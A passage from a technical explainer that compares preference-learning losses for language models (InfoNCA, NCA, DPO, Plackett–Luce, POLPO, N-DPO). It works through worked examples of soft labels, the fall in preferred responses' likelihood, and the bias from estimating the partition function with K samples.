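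InfoNCA and the sum of pairwise losses can still produce different training steps. Suppose a group contains a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and exponentiated rewards of 9, 3 and 1. InfoNCA's soft labels are then 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. Every prediction starts at 0.33, so the first step lowers the partly correct answer's predicted probability. In the sum over pairs, this answer has a label of 0.25 against the correct answer and 0.75 against the wrong one. Both predictions start at 0.5, so the two gradients on its implicit reward cancel. At the optimum of either loss, its implicit reward is halfway between the other two. A model that cannot fit all the labels would fit them differently under the two losses.

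With hard labels, the losses also have different targets. The table shows the first push that each of three losses gives to four responses with different rewards. The last column gives the probability the model initially assigns to the labels, and each loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

| Hard-label loss | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Probability of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
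| One four-way choice | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1/4 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1/8 |
| DPO, all six pairs | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1/64 |

None of these losses has a finite optimum. The four-way choice separates only the best response from the rest of its group and pushes the second-best down as hard as the worst. DPO on all six pairs pushes the second-best up and drives every pair apart without limit.

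On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues tried both DPO variants in the table, and both scored below InfoNCA on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. They write that this is expected because InfoNCA is theoretically guaranteed to reach the optimal policy, while combinations of DPO losses are not.

This explanation is doubtful because the guarantee depends on the soft labels, not the K-way softmax. DPO summed over all pairs has the same guarantee if its labels are soft, while a K-way softmax with hard labels has none. The InfoNCA labels in the experiment were also nearly hard, and with such labels training probably stops far short of the guaranteed optimum. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the trained models. The different weights on the lower-ranked responses are a more likely cause, although the experiment does not isolate their effect.

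### Learning from a whole ranking

The link between soft labels and random choices also holds for more than two responses. If a person picks one favourite out of K responses, choosing response i with probability p_i, the expected value of −log q_i is the InfoNCA loss.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to a full ranking. A person picks a favourite from all K responses, then a favourite from the remaining K − 1, and so on. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

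P(y₁, y₂, …, y_K) = Π_k [ exp(r_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r_j) ]

For the correct, partly correct and wrong answers above, this is 9/13 × 3/4 = 0.52.

Rafailov and colleagues extended DPO to rankings of K responses in an appendix, using the Plackett-Luce model. Under this model, a ranking's probability is a product of K factors, one for each position. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, with implicit rewards in place of the reward r, and the partition function cancels from every factor. At K = 2, the second factor is always 1, so the loss is ordinary DPO.

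The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the responses, whereas InfoNCA also uses the sizes of the rewards. When α approaches zero and there are no ties, InfoNCA keeps only the first factor of the Plackett–Luce product, the choice of the best response. If the data always give the same ranking, the Plackett–Luce loss has no finite optimum either. Its first pushes on the four responses in the table would be +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08.

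The full-ranking loss also differs from DPO summed over all pairs. At the start of training, it gives each of the 24 possible rankings of four responses a probability of 1/24, whereas the sum over pairs gives each a probability of 1/64. The sum treats the six comparisons as independent, so some of the probability goes to circular results that no ranking can produce.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Plackett–Luce loss to incomplete rankings. Its method, POLPO, is for tasks with several automatic checks, such as the tests for a computer program. One response ranks above another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more.

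For example, suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3, and C passes only test 1. A beats C, but B is not comparable with either. POLPO adds the probabilities of all complete rankings that put A before C. The total is exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_C)), where s is the implicit reward, so the loss is the DPO loss for A and C. If one response beats all the others, and the others are not comparable with each other, the loss is the K-way softmax with a hard label. Unlike InfoNCA, POLPO does not pull together responses with identical results, because it sets no target for such pairs.

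Yamashita and colleagues also trained models with a sum of pairwise DPO losses on the same comparisons. They used eight responses per prompt and averaged the results over three training runs. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 44.7% of the problems with POLPO and 39.7% with the pairwise sum. The gap was smaller for a 4-billion-parameter model, which solved 67.9% and 66.3%. On IFM5, which tests whether responses satisfy several instructions at once, the scores were 61.3% and 61.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

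## Can a loss fix how probable each response is, and not only the ratios between them?

Every loss so far depends only on the differences between the implicit rewards of responses to the same prompt. The log Z(x) term therefore cancels, but the loss does not control how probable any single response is. In the group of four with one correct answer, implicit rewards of 1.61 for the correct response and −0.59 for each of the others match the soft labels of 0.75 and 0.083. Lowering every reward by 10, to −8.39 and −10.59, gives the same InfoNCA loss. At β = 1, the lower rewards make the correct response about 4,400 times less probable than it was under the reference model.

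In practice the probabilities tend to drift downwards. Chen and colleagues describe it as well known that all responses, including preferred ones, steadily become less probable during DPO training, and they found the same trend in InfoNCA. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected responses in the test data also become much less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes less probable while the loss keeps improving.

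### Where the lost probability goes

A language model cannot make all its responses less probable at once, because its probabilities always add up to one. If the loss covered every possible response, the level would therefore not be free. At InfoNCA's full optimum, r_θ = r/α + C(x), and normalisation forces

C(x) = −β log E_μ[ exp( r(x,y)/(αβ) ) ]

which is −log Z(x) when β = 1. The response with the highest reward then has an implicit reward of at least zero, since an average cannot exceed the maximum. Chen and colleagues list this property as an advantage of NCA and mark it "not guaranteed" for InfoNCA. For an actual language model at the full optimum, InfoNCA has it as well.

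Training never gets near that optimum, because the data contain only a handful of responses per prompt and the rest of the probability lies on other responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.4 and B and C 0.3 each. The data only include comparisons in which B is preferred to A, so C never appears. Suppose training makes B twice as probable as A. The table shows two policies with this ratio.

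| Policy | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (never seen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First possible result | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Second possible result | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

DPO assigns both results the same loss. In the second, the preferred response has become less probable, and the model mostly gives an answer that the data contain no information about.

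This explains why the fall is possible, but not why it happens. For that, one has to look at the parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π_θ for the preferred and the rejected response. A DPO step on this pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so for a small step the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

g_w · (g_w − g_l) = |g_w|² − g_w · g_l

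The first term is the intended increase in the preferred response's probability. The second is a side effect of lowering the rejected response's probability, because both probabilities depend on the same parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger, the second term can outweigh the first, making the preferred response less probable. The margin still grows, in proportion to |g_w − g_l|².

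A training step on one pair can make the preferred response less probable only because responses share parameters. If each response had its own adjustable score, and a softmax over all responses turned the scores into probabilities, the step would always make the preferred response more probable.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) points out that DPO's gradient fades once the margin between the two responses is wide, whatever their absolute probabilities, so training does little to raise the probability of a response that has become less likely.

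A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases of the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. They produced catastrophic cases even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses.

### Guessing the source of a single response

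InfoNCA came from a choice among K items. NCA, the second loss of Chen and colleagues, goes back to the yes-or-no classifier of Gutmann and Hyvärinen, which recovers the scale of a distribution as well as its ratios. In the imagined task, a coin toss decides whether a single response comes from π* or from μ. Someone who sees the response and its reward has to say which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from π* is

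π*(y|x) / ( π*(y|x) + μ(y|x) ) = exp(r/α) / ( exp(r/α) + Z(x) )

In the running example, this is 9/10.8 = 0.83 for a correct answer and 1/2.8 = 0.36 for a wrong one.

Z(x) does not cancel this time, because there is no second response to compare with. Chen and colleagues absorb it into the implicit reward. They define the model as π_θ = μ exp(r_θ), with no separate normalising constant, which makes the predicted probability σ(r_θ). The best fit is then

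r_θ(x,y) = r(x,y)/α − log Z(x)

InfoNCA's optimum has an arbitrary C(x) in place of −log Z(x). With −log Z(x), the model also has to learn the level, and the two values in the example are 1.61 and −0.59.

Half of the responses in this task come from π*, which nobody can sample. Importance weights again allow all of them to come from μ:

L_ideal = −E_{y from μ} [ ( exp(r/α) / Z(x) ) log σ(r_θ) + log σ(−r_θ) ]

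The weight still contains Z(x), and as with InfoNCA, Chen and colleagues estimate it from the K responses in the group. This turns the weights into soft labels and gives the NCA loss for one prompt:

L = −Σ_i [ p_i log σ( r_θ(x,y_i) ) + (1/K) log σ( −r_θ(x,y_i) ) ]

The first term raises each implicit reward with a strength set by its soft label. The second term lowers all of them with equal strength. Differentiating shows the net push on response i:

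p_i − ( p_i + 1/K ) σ( r_θ(x,y_i) )

The push on each response is zero when r_θ reaches its target, log(K p_i). The target is above zero if the soft label p_i exceeds 1/K, the label each response would have if all K were equally good. For the group of four, the targets are log 3 = 1.10 for the correct answer and −1.10 for each wrong one. The gap of 2.20 between them is right, but both targets are 0.51 too low because the estimate of Z from this group is 3 and the true value is 1.8. The next section deals with such errors.

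At the start of training, every σ(r_θ) is 1/2, so NCA's push is half of p_i − 1/K, which is exactly half of InfoNCA's first push. The first steps therefore point in the same direction, and if shared parameters make the preferred response less probable under one loss, they also do so under the other. The losses differ after that. If all K implicit rewards fall by the same amount, InfoNCA's pushes don't change, but NCA's raising term grows and its lowering term shrinks.

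### A finite target for the preferred response

With two responses and α near zero, the soft labels are 1 and 0. Writing r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, NCA becomes

L = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l)

The push on the preferred response is 1 − 1.5 σ(r_w), which is zero at r_w = log 2 ≈ 0.69. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives the same value. The push on the rejected response is −0.5 σ(r_l), which is always negative, so its implicit reward has no finite target. The margin can therefore still grow without limit, as in DPO, but only because the rejected response's implicit reward can keep falling.

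The table compares the pushes of the two losses. The last three rows have the same margin of 2 at different levels.

| r_w | r_l | DPO: preferred | DPO: rejected | NCA: preferred | NCA: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.12 | −0.12 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| 0.69 | −1.31 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.11 |
| −2 | −4 | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.82 | −0.01 |

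In the last row, both responses have become much less probable. DPO's update stays the same, while NCA's goes almost entirely toward raising the probability of the preferred response.

If a response's implicit reward is log 2, the policy gives it 2^(1/β) times the probability that the reference model does. A target of log 2 for the preferred response therefore doubles its probability at β = 1, but multiplies it by 1,024 at β = 0.1 and by about 10^30 at β = 0.01. A long response's probability can grow by such factors without exceeding 1, since a response of several hundred tokens often starts with a probability far below 10^−30.

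### NCA's stated optimum and the choice of β

Chen and colleagues proved that the ideal loss is lowest at r_θ = r/α − log Z(x). As with InfoNCA, the theorem defines the policy without β, while the practical loss uses r_θ = β log(π_θ/μ). This difference only changed the temperature for InfoNCA, but it makes the stated optimum unreachable for NCA. The argument below is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions.

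The average of exp(r/α)/Z(x) over responses from μ is one, by the definition of Z(x). At the stated optimum, exp(r_θ) must therefore also average to one, a condition that Chen and colleagues call self-normalisation. In the practical loss, exp(r_θ) is (π_θ/μ)^β. For β between 0 and 1, raising to the power β is a concave function, and Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average:

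E_μ[ (π_θ/μ)^β ] ≤ ( E_μ[ π_θ/μ ] )^β = 1

The last step holds because π_θ sums to one. The two sides are equal only if π_θ/μ is the same for every response, which means π_θ = μ. So when β is below 1, only the untrained policy meets the condition, and no policy reaches the stated optimum unless all rewards are equal. When β = 1, every policy meets the condition.

In the running example, with β = 0.5, an implicit reward of 1.61 for correct answers requires a ratio of 5² = 25, which would raise their probability from 0.1 to 2.5, above the maximum of 1. The table gives the total probability that the stated optimum would need, and the policy that minimises the ideal NCA loss among policies whose probabilities sum to 1.

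| β | Total probability needed | Chance of a correct answer, best possible NCA policy | Chance of a correct answer, InfoNCA optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 977,000 | 0.9975 | 0.999999997 |

At small β, NCA's optimum is less extreme than InfoNCA's, but neither is π*. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.01 by default and 0.1 in their reasoning experiments, so their theorem does not apply to the models they trained.

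NCA can still keep the preferred responses in a dataset probable, because the inequality concerns all responses together, while the practical loss covers only the few in the data. Each of those can reach its own target by taking probability from unsampled responses. At small β, the loss still pushes the observed responses back toward their targets, but it no longer guarantees that the policy as a whole is optimal.

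### Reasoning tasks

Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of preferred and rejected solutions to reasoning problems, with added pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B for one pass through the data. The table shows the average score on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
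| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The preferred responses became less probable under DPO and more probable under NCA. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that this explains the scores, because the preferred response in reasoning data is often the correct solution, and a model that makes it less probable loses useful information.

NCA's ten-point average lead over DPO on the smaller model comes almost entirely from three sets of school-level word problems. On one of them, SVAMP, the model scored 65.3 after NCA and 34.1 after DPO. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, DPO led by 31.7 to 26.8. NCA raised the larger model's average by only 1.6 points, so most of its lead over DPO there comes from DPO lowering the average. Both losses used β = 0.1 throughout, but the same β does not make them equally strong.

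A later comparison, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), tuned each method separately and reached the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5 models on the mathematics part of UltraInteract, searched over at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, then averaged the success rate on six mathematics benchmarks over four random seeds.

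| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 30.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |

The standard deviations between seeds were at most 0.4 points, so NCA's deficit is small but real. DPO did not harm reasoning here. Its best settings for the 7B model were β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, the values Chen and colleagues used, so poor tuning of DPO is not an obvious explanation for their result. The base models, training data mix and benchmarks all differ, and any of these may matter.

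NCA did best at far smaller values of β, 0.001 for the 7B model and 0.0001 for the 14B model. At β = 0.001, an implicit reward of log 2 requires a log-ratio to the reference model of 693. Unless training moves log-ratios by hundreds, σ(r_θ) stays close to 1/2 and the pushes stay near their starting values of +0.25 and −0.25. The restoring force therefore probably had little effect in the best NCA runs.

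Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same pattern for three other losses that, like NCA, score each response separately. On the 14B model, all four did worse than DPO and the three other pairwise losses in the main comparison. The gap also appeared when they trained larger models on UltraFeedback, but not on an easy summarisation task, where NCA won 91.8% of comparisons and DPO 91.2%.

They suspect that losses like NCA waste some of a model's capacity. Some prompts have higher average scores than others, and a pairwise loss does not depend on that average. A loss with separate targets keeps adjusting the average, even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which leaves less capacity for harder pairs. They report support from a toy experiment with very small networks, but they call it an open question whether removing such differences between prompts is good or bad.

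### Does the fall itself do harm?

Vu and colleagues tested separately whether the preferred response keeps its probability and whether the model gets better. They trained CosyVoice, a model that produces speech as a sequence of tokens. The preferred responses were either human recordings or output from a stronger speech model, and the rejected ones were CosyVoice's own attempts. They measured how the log-probability of the preferred speech changed and how many words a speech recogniser got wrong in transcribing the model's new output. The results below are for β = 0.1.

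| Preferred speech | Loss | Change in log-probability per token | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | | 0 | 3.87% |
| Human recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 4.59% |
| Human recordings | NCA | +0.033 | 3.76% |
| Synthetic speech | DPO | −0.318 | 3.27% |
| Synthetic speech | NCA | +0.038 | 3.62% |

With human recordings, NCA made 96% of the preferred sequences more probable, as its derivation predicts, while DPO made none more probable. The effect on speech quality depended on the data. DPO made the speech harder to understand when trained with recordings, but with synthetic speech it produced clearer speech than NCA, even though it lowered the preferred responses' probability by almost as much as it had with recordings.

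NCA was much safer than DPO when β was small. At β = 0.01 with human recordings, DPO's error rate rose to 29.8%, while NCA's was 3.67%. Part of the reason may be that NCA changes the model less. In the runs with synthetic speech, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured per token on the preferred sequences, was 0.391 after DPO and 0.018 after NCA. These are single runs, so the small differences in error rate mean little, but DPO's increase at β = 0.01 is far too large to be noise.

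APO-zero, another loss in the comparison, raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, without a finite target for either. It also made the preferred speech more probable, by 0.083 per token with recordings, and had an error rate of 3.73%. So adjusting each response's probability separately seems to be enough to prevent the preferred response from becoming less probable, and the exact target of log 2 may matter little.

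### Penalising changes in the pair's total

Im and colleagues keep DPO's comparison and add a penalty on the level. In their three-response example, holding the total for A and B at 0.7 keeps C at 0.3 and leaves only the first of the two results in the table. In its simplest form, the penalty is

λ ( log [ ( π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x) ) / ( μ(y_w|x) + μ(y_l|x) ) ] )²

where λ sets its strength. It is zero when the pair is as probable in total as it was under the reference model. NCA has a target for each response, while this penalty has one for the pair and leaves the division between them to DPO.

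A response's probability shrinks with every token, so a small difference in length could dominate the sum. Im and colleagues therefore replace each probability π(y|x) with π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, where |y| is the number of tokens. They make the same change in the DPO loss and call the result N-DPO.

The change also makes the penalty hold a typical token probability in place, instead of the pair's share of the total probability. For example, a 200-token response with a probability of e^−200 enters the sum as e^−1 ≈ 0.37. The pair's share is negligible for responses of this length anyway. The example with A, B and C is exact only for very short responses.

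The target policy π* does not generally keep a pair's total probability fixed either. If μ gives one correct and one wrong answer equal probability in the running example, π* multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0.56, so their total grows by a factor of 2.8. After length normalisation, this conflicts only slightly with the penalty, because a factor of 5 spread over 200 tokens changes each token's probability by less than 1%. In its final form, the penalty mostly resists large drifts.

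Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to GPT-4's, here with a correction for length. The last two columns show the average change after training on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
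| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |

N-DPO beats DPO in every row, but much of the gain may come from length normalisation. When Im and colleagues set λ to zero and kept the normalisation, the AlpacaEval scores fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO's own scores were different in that test, such as 29.4 for the Llama model, so the two sets of results are hard to combine. Adding the penalty to SimPO, which already normalises for length and uses no reference model, slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score for two models. It raised the score for OLMo, but OLMo's benchmark average fell by 4.8 points.

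Im and colleagues also tried raising the probability of the preferred responses directly, by adding a term to DPO that trains the model to imitate them. The Llama model's AlpacaEval score fell from 18.8 before training to 4.1 after it. The study did not test NCA.

Their analysis of individual tokens helps explain how a model can improve while its preferred responses become less probable. After DPO, most tokens in the Llama model's responses had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in each response was typically around −10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the fall, and the rest of the response is nearly as probable as before. On this model, the penalty mainly reduced those extreme drops.

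The other two models, Mistral and OLMo, fit this explanation less well. For Mistral, the average log-ratio per token was −0.48 after N-DPO and −0.30 after DPO. For OLMo, it was −0.38 after N-DPO and −0.16 after DPO. The N-DPO runs used about three times the learning rate, which may be why token probabilities fell further. Both models still scored higher with N-DPO, so keeping token probabilities up cannot fully explain its better results.

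## Does using only K samples bias the policy that is learned?

InfoNCA and NCA replace the partition function Z(x) with Ẑ, the average of exp(r/α) over one group of K responses. Chen and colleagues write that K determines how accurate this estimate is.

A poor estimate can distort the loss value, the gradient, or the policy that minimises the loss. In InfoNCA it distorts the value and the gradient, but the minimising policy stays the same as long as the model can represent it. In NCA the minimising policy changes too. This section uses β = 1 unless stated otherwise, so the correct policy is always π*.

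### The weight that InfoNCA leaves out

In the ideal InfoNCA loss, log q_i has the weight exp(r_i/α) / (K Z(x)). In the practical loss it has the soft label p_i, which equals exp(r_i/α) / (K Ẑ). The first is the second multiplied by Ẑ/Z(x), so

L_ideal = E[ ( Ẑ / Z(x) ) × ( −Σ_i p_i log q_i ) ]

The right-hand bracket is the InfoNCA loss for one group. The factor Ẑ/Z(x) is the same for all K responses in the group and averages to one over many groups. The ideal loss is therefore the InfoNCA loss with more weight on groups that contain good responses. The table shows this for groups of four in the running example, where Z is 1.8.

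| Correct answers in the group | Share of groups drawn from μ | Ẑ | Ẑ/Z | Share of weight in the ideal loss | Lowest loss for the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65.6% | 1 | 0.56 | 36.5% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 3 | 1.67 | 48.6% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 5 | 2.78 | 13.5% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 7 | 3.89 | 1.4% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9 | 5.00 | 0.05% | 1.39 |

The lowest average loss is 1.07 with the ideal weights and 1.21 without them, so the value of the loss is biased. But both minima occur at the same policy, π*. Within each group, the cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions q equal the soft labels p. The policy π* achieves this in every group at once, so it minimises the average loss for any positive weights.

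No other policy does equally well. When two responses appear in the same group, minimising the loss fixes the difference between their implicit rewards, and if K is at least 2, any two responses that μ can produce will sometimes appear together. With K = 1, the softmax is always 1, so the loss is always zero and nothing is learned. For K of 2 or more, InfoNCA's best policy therefore does not depend on how accurate Ẑ is. If a larger K improves results, it must do so without changing the best policy.

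### A biased gradient that vanishes in the right place

Suppose all correct answers share one implicit reward and all wrong answers share another. Training then only has to find the gap between the two. The table shows the average push on this gap at the start of training, when the policy is still μ.

| K | Ideal loss | InfoNCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.259 |
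| Limit of large K | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The limit, 0.4, is the push from the forward KL divergence KL(π*‖π_θ), which here equals the target's accuracy minus the policy's, 0.5 − 0.1. At K = 4, using InfoNCA to estimate the gradient of that divergence would give less than half the correct value. In this example, though, InfoNCA's push always has the correct sign and reaches zero at the correct gap, 2.20.

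Pandey and colleagues proved the general version for BRAIn. Their gradient is the difference of two self-normalised estimates, one with weights p_i and one with weights q_i. They point out that self-normalisation biases such estimates, and that training with a biased gradient often optimises something other than the intended objective. Here it does optimise something else, but the other objective has the same solution. They define a self-normalised KL divergence,

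D_K = E_{y_1,…,y_K}[ Σ_i p_i log( p_i / q_i ) ]

which compares soft labels with predictions inside each group and averages the result over groups. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that the BRAIn gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of −D_K. Theorem 4.3 shows that D_K is zero only when the policy equals the target.

For any policy other than π*, the proof of the second theorem constructs a group of responses on which the policy's prediction differs from the soft label. Such a policy gives some response too little probability and, because both distributions sum to one, gives another too much. In a group with one copy of the first response and K − 1 copies of the second, the soft label of the first response is larger than the policy's prediction. For example, a policy that is right 30% of the time predicts 0.56 for a single correct answer among four, where the soft label is 0.75. Such a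 group has a positive probability of being sampled, so D_K is positive.

At π*, the two estimates contain exactly the same errors, so subtracting one from the other cancels them in every group. Without the second estimate, the gradient would be that of weighted imitation, and the best policy would change with K, as described below for NCA.

### What a larger K does for noise contrastive estimation

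Ma and Collins analysed the older setting, in which the data contain real samples from the target distribution. They count only the noise items, so their K is one less than the K used here. They prove that the K-way choice finds the right parameters even with one noise item, using an argument with the same structure as the one above. They write the objective as a cross-entropy within each group, averaged over groups, and only need every group to have a positive weight.

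The K-way choice has a guarantee at fixed K. An earlier method that looks almost the same used importance sampling to approximate the likelihood gradient, and its bias goes to zero only as K grows.

A larger K reduces random error. Ma and Collins compared each method's mean squared error with that of maximum likelihood, which is the lowest achievable with a large dataset. They proved that, once K is large enough, the excess is at most proportional to 1/√K for the K-way choice and 1/K for the yes-or-no classifier. In simulations with 100 possible labels, the K-way method needed a large K when training examples were few, but a very small K was enough when the training set was large.

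They also trained language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the test text. For the largest model, K-way training gave 79.3 with 200 noise words and 77.5 with 1,600, compared with 78.4 for maximum likelihood. These rates and scores don't carry over directly to InfoNCA, which computes its labels from rewards and leaves out the group weights. But in InfoNCA too, more data corrects the random error, and a larger K makes better use of each example.

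The yes-or-no classifier needs a stronger assumption, as a small counterexample from Ma and Collins shows. It has two equally common inputs and two possible outputs. The true unnormalised scores are 1 and 3 for the first input and 3 and 3 for the second, so Z is 4 for the first and 6 for the second. The model has one parameter for the score of 1, another shared by the three scores of 3, and a single normalising constant for both inputs. The true probabilities in the three cases that share a parameter are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. The classifier can only fit their average, 7/12, so the fitted model gives the first output for the first input a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. Neither more data nor a larger K corrects this. The K-way choice finds the right parameters because each input's Z cancels.

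NCA is derived from the yes-or-no classifier, but it does not have this failure at β = 1. A language model's probabilities sum to one given any prompt, so the policy needs no separate constant for each prompt. NCA's difficulty comes from the estimate Ẑ.

### NCA and soft best-of-K

NCA's targets were 0.51 too low in the earlier group of four with one correct answer. In an all-wrong group, Ẑ is 1 and every target is zero, which is 0.59 too high. These errors do not average out over many groups. A correct answer always appears in a group with a high Ẑ, partly because it contributes 9/4 to the average itself, so its weight is nearly always divided by too large a number.

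To see where NCA ends up, average its loss over all groups drawn from μ. Let s_K(y|x) be the probability of ending with response y after drawing K responses from μ and keeping one of them, chosen with the soft labels as probabilities. In the first term of the loss, response y then has total weight s_K(y|x). In the second term, which treats all responses alike, it has weight μ(y|x). The average loss is

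−Σ_y [ s_K(y|x) log σ( r_θ(x,y) ) + μ(y|x) log σ( −r_θ(x,y) ) ]

This is the loss of a classifier that separates samples of s_K from samples of μ. It is lowest when exp(r_θ) = s_K/μ, and at β = 1 that means π_θ = s_K. So NCA trains the policy to reproduce the draw-and-keep procedure, whatever K is, and does not reach π* at any finite K unless all rewards are equal. Weighted imitation, which is BRAIn without its subtraction, has the same optimum when the samples come from μ. (For β below 1, the inequality in the previous section applies to s_K as it did to π*, so no policy reaches NCA's stated target.)

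Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, proposed the same procedure as a way to answer prompts without any training. They call it soft best-of-n because it becomes ordinary best-of-n sampling, which always keeps the highest-scoring response, as α approaches zero. They derived its exact distribution, which in this notation is

s_K(y|x) / μ(y|x) = E[ K exp(r(x,y)/α) / ( exp(r(x,y)/α) + Σ_{j=2}^{K} exp(r_j/α) ) ]

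where the average is over the other K − 1 responses. The fraction without the factor K is below one, so no response can become more than K times as probable as it was under μ. If μ is right once in a hundred tries and the target policy half the time, NCA with four responses cannot get beyond 4%, however long it trains. InfoNCA's optimum is 50% even with two.

The table gives the exact values for the running example, where the target policy is right with probability 0.5. Verdun and colleagues proved the upper bound in the last column, log(1 + V/K), where V is the variance of exp(r/α) divided by Z². In this example, V is 1.78.

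| K | Chance of a correct answer under s_K | Shortfall | KL(π*‖s_K) | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.328 | 0.281 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.266 | 0.234 | 0.124 | 0.368 |
| 8 | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.041 | 0.201 |
| 16 | 0.426 | 0.074 | 0.011 | 0.105 |
| 32 | 0.464 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The shortfall approaches 1.11/K, so getting within 0.01 of the target would take about 110 responses per group. Subtracting μ's accuracy of 0.1 from the second column gives InfoNCA's first pushes in the earlier table. Both losses therefore start by moving towards s_K, but InfoNCA continues past it.

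The upper bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K, but each doubling of K eventually divides the exact KL divergence by about four, so the divergence shrinks like 1/K². This contradicts Verdun and colleagues, who state that the 1/K rate is tight and illustrate it with an example of the same form as this one, two outcomes with rewards 0 and 1. Their formula for the two-outcome case, V/K, is also larger than their own upper bound. The upper bound is correct, but NCA's error falls faster than 1/K when the weights are bounded.

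Their bound on the loss of reward is much tighter. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward of s_K is lower than the target's by a fraction of at most M/(M + K), where M + 1 is the largest possible value of exp(r/α)/Z. In the example, M is 4, so the bound at K = 4 is 50%, and the actual shortfall is 47%. M can be very large when α is small.

### How large does K have to be?

As K grows, Ẑ approaches Z, InfoNCA's gradient approaches that of the forward KL divergence, and s_K approaches π*. How fast this happens depends on how far the target is from μ.

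Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the required number of samples is roughly exp(KL(π*‖μ)), in this notation. They measured the estimate's average absolute error. Sample sizes are usually chosen from the variance of the estimate, which they found often gives a number far above what is needed. For a response drawn from the target π*, log(π*/μ) has mean KL(π*‖μ). If it typically varies around this mean by s, a sample size well above exp(KL + s) is enough, and one well below exp(KL − s) is not.

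They proved the same for self-normalised estimates, the kind used here. With too few samples, the estimate goes wrong in a way that is hard to notice. For example, only a small fraction of the target's probability lies on responses with unusually low ratios π*/μ, but the estimate of that fraction is almost certain to be 1, because the sample contains only such responses. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived related lower limits that hold for any finite sample.

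For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, with α = 0.1, KL(π*‖μ) is 50 and exp(50) is about 5 × 10^21. The variance is about exp(100), or 10^43, so a criterion based on it would be far stricter. Matrenok and colleagues' figure of 10^40 is roughly that large. No training run uses close to either number of samples.

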